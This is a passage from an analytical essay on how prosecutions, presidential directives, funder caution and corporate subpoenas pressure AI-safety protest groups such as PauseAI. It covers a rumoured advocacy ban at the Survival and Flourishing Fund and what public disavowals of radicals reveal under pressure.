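The government used this power against Palestine Action in July 2025, after activists broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. The group had mainly targeted arms companies, using direct action that damaged property. Over the following months, police arrested more than 2,000 people, many of whom were sitting quietly with signs supporting the group. In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful, partly because it interfered too much with freedom of expression and assembly. The court left the ban in force while the government appealed.

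In the United States, holding up such a sign for a domestic protest group would be protected speech. The American ban on "material support" for organisations covers only foreign groups on an official list. A separate law makes it a crime to give anyone money, training or equipment while knowing or intending that it will help them commit certain terrorism-related crimes. Independent advocacy for a listed foreign group is also legal, but the Supreme Court ruled in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) that Congress may punish advocacy coordinated with the group.

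In Britain, anyone who knows or believes they have information that could help prevent a terrorist act also commits a crime if they don't tell the police, unless they have a reasonable excuse. A PauseAI volunteer in London who learned of a plan to firebomb a data centre would therefore probably have a legal duty to report it.

British prosecutors can punish people for planning a disruptive protest together even if their group isn't banned. In July 2024 a court jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for conspiring to cause a public nuisance. They had spoken on a video call to recruit people for the November 2022 protests on the M25 motorway. Roger Hallam received five years and the others four, although an appeals court later shortened the sentences. This case is more relevant to British AI groups than Palestine Action's, because Pull the Plug already disrupts events but none of the groups is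 known for damaging property. A PauseAI member who joined a call to plan a motorway blockade could go to prison even without taking part in it.

### Washington's interest in funders

In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on "domestic terrorism and organized political violence", known as NSPM-7. It directed federal law enforcement to investigate networks behind political violence, including their funders and the staff of organisations that aid them. It also directed the Internal Revenue Service to ensure that no tax-exempt group finances such violence, directly or indirectly. The memorandum lists views it associates with violence, such as hostility to capitalism and Christianity, and does not mention AI.

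A presidential memorandum can't create a crime or change what Claiborne protects. But an investigation is expensive for a non-profit, and officials can start one long before they have to prove anything. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the administration has announced plans to prosecute organisations that fund groups that have organised protests. So funders now also have to distance themselves from radicals. The Bread & Roses fund, which describes civil disobedience on its website as a crucial part of community organising, has had to insist that it doesn't encourage its grantees to break the law.

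Donors may also withdraw before a court has decided anything. After prosecutors indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation, the MacArthur Foundation wrote in *Integrity, Rule of Law, and the Freedom to Give* that the case raised "fundamental questions for grantmakers" that might want to support a group facing charges. The foundation defended the freedom to give and said it relied on careful checks and work with its grantees. A more timid funder could withhold money until the trial, and a group that lives from grant to grant might not survive that long.

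Funders have also reacted to what groups say. The San Francisco Foundation complained that some foundations had put anti-protest clauses into grant agreements, or cancelled grants to non-profits involved in protests, after groups expressed solidarity with Palestine. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit a Quarter of Its Budget* describes a funder that read a post by an Asian-American advocacy group as "welcoming" the October 2023 attack on Israel. The group's director sharply denied this and said the post was about the causes of the violence. The group lost the funding, though no court would have held it liable for the attack.

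### Did a major funder bar advocacy?

A similar story circulated about AI safety in September 2026. A commenter on PauseAI's break with PauseAI US wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked all money for advocacy, and therefore for PauseAI. The commenter said the fund had also refused to support anything resembling a call for violence, including a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. The commenter thought this had made PauseAI paranoid about offending large donors.

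The fund has independent assessors recommend grants, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its published list of grants contradicts the main part of the claim. In the 2026 round it recommended that PauseAI's international organisation receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supports Coefficient Giving. PauseAI's German chapter received another $38,000. Together these grants are about 2.4 per cent of the $63.64 million the fund expected to distribute from its main round.

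The written rules don't contain such a bar either. In announcing its 2026 round, the fund invited applications for "policy advocacy" on climate change and "legislative advocacy" on animal welfare. Neither the announcement nor the fund's general guidance for applicants mentions calls for violence or jokes about it.

Some of the grants fit the rumour. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm and $516,000 for Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation. None of the three appears among the 2026 grants. They may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere, and different assessors take part each year. But the list would look much the same if the fund had become warier of advocacy and later made an exception for PauseAI.

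Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, can also decline to facilitate a grant that the fund's assessors like if the company thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. The company expects to refuse more AI-related grants if "AI-related chaos" increases, but does not mention advocacy or violence there.

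The company asked nine organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 difficult grant proposals. Four agreed to be named, including the Center for AI Safety and the research organisation FAR.AI, which both received grants in the same round. The opinions are not binding, and the company doesn't reveal how any organisation answered. Early messages to grant assessors wrongly described the nine organisations as able to approve or veto grants, and the company's chief executive took responsibility for the mistake. That mistake may have started a rumour of a ban, although the commenter's details about jokes must have come from somewhere else. A private rule may also have existed for a while.

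Moderate groups therefore have to consider what their peers will say about them in confidence. An applicant that stays silent about a blockade might reasonably fear that one of five unnamed organisations will tell the company that the applicant is too risky.

PauseAI US does not appear on the 2026 list. The list doesn't show whether the group applied, so its absence may not be a penalty for Elmore's attacks on people's character. Its trouble with the fund also began before the break. Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, wrote that she had been "caught off-guard" when the main round gave PauseAI US nothing after it had received several smaller grants. The fund gives feedback only to successful applicants, so those it rejects have to guess why.

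Other evidence suggests that protest ties matter less to funders than campaigners fear. One writer suggested that funding AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, would have been "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because the camp's leadership had joined Stop AI protests. The head of the team that had evaluated the camp disagreed, saying that the team had decided against funding it earlier and that the protests had played no part. The head added that the team was unlikely to treat leaders' involvement in protests, on its own, as a significant factor for programmes of that kind. Funders have an obvious reason to deny that protests influence them, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the camp in 2025 and 2026.

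### OpenAI's subpoenas

AI companies can also demand to know whom their critics work with. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with one at home. It asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked his group for a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others it had spoken to about the restructuring.

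Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting Musk's position, and Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the company's critics. Both groups denied taking money from Musk. Some people at OpenAI were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

These groups lobby and publish, and nobody accused them of helping blockaders. But the subpoenas show what OpenAI's lawyers would ask for in a lawsuit over a blockade. A private agreement between moderates and radicals would probably leave messages, and a court could order both sides to hand them over. Campaigners have some protection under NAACP v. Alabama (1958), in which the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the NAACP's membership lists because exposure would deter people from joining. The ruling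 protects ordinary members much better than it protects leaders who have discussed an unlawful act.

Lawyers for protesters can also use subpoenas. In November 2025 an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office served Sam Altman, on stage at a public event, with a subpoena to testify in the trial of Stop AI members.

### What a disavowal under pressure tells people

Pressure from prosecutors, funders and companies gives every group a reason to denounce radicals, whatever it thinks of them, so a listener learns less from a denunciation. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 per cent of moderate groups sincerely reject blockades and the rest privately approve. Under little pressure, 60 per cent of the groups that reject blockades and 10 per cent of those that approve publicly disavow the blockaders, so about 93 per cent of disavowals are sincere. Under strong pressure, those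 rates rise to 95 and 70 per cent, and only 76 per cent of disavowals are sincere.

| | Chance that a group that disavows is sincere | Chance that a silent group sincerely rejects blockades |
|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | 93% | 51% |
| Strong pressure | 76% | 28% |

A listener who starts at 70 per cent confidence learns a lot from a disavowal made under little pressure and hardly anything from one made under heavy pressure. In Britain, nobody can infer much from a charity's failure to express support for Palestine Action, since expressing it could be a crime.

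Once pressure from officials or donors has led almost every group to disavow radicals, a group that keeps quiet looks as though it approves of them, even if it has other reasons. It may object to officials or donors dictating its statements, or may not want to make life harder for people facing jail. Pressure therefore makes it riskier to tolerate radicals quietly, but it doesn't make disavowals more sincere.

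PauseAI's September letter illustrates the difficulty. Applications for the fund's main round closed in April, and the letter came out around the start of September, the month recommendations were due. If the commenter was right that PauseAI believed how it spoke could cost it money, outsiders can learn less about its principles from the letter, even if there was no rule to that effect. But PauseAI may already have known that it would get the grants, and it had plenty of other reasons to distance itself from PauseAI US.

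PauseAI's rule against illegal protest is easier to interpret, because its leaders were already enforcing it in 2024, before the memorandum, the subpoenas or the funding rumours. The group lost Stop AI's founders over the rule.
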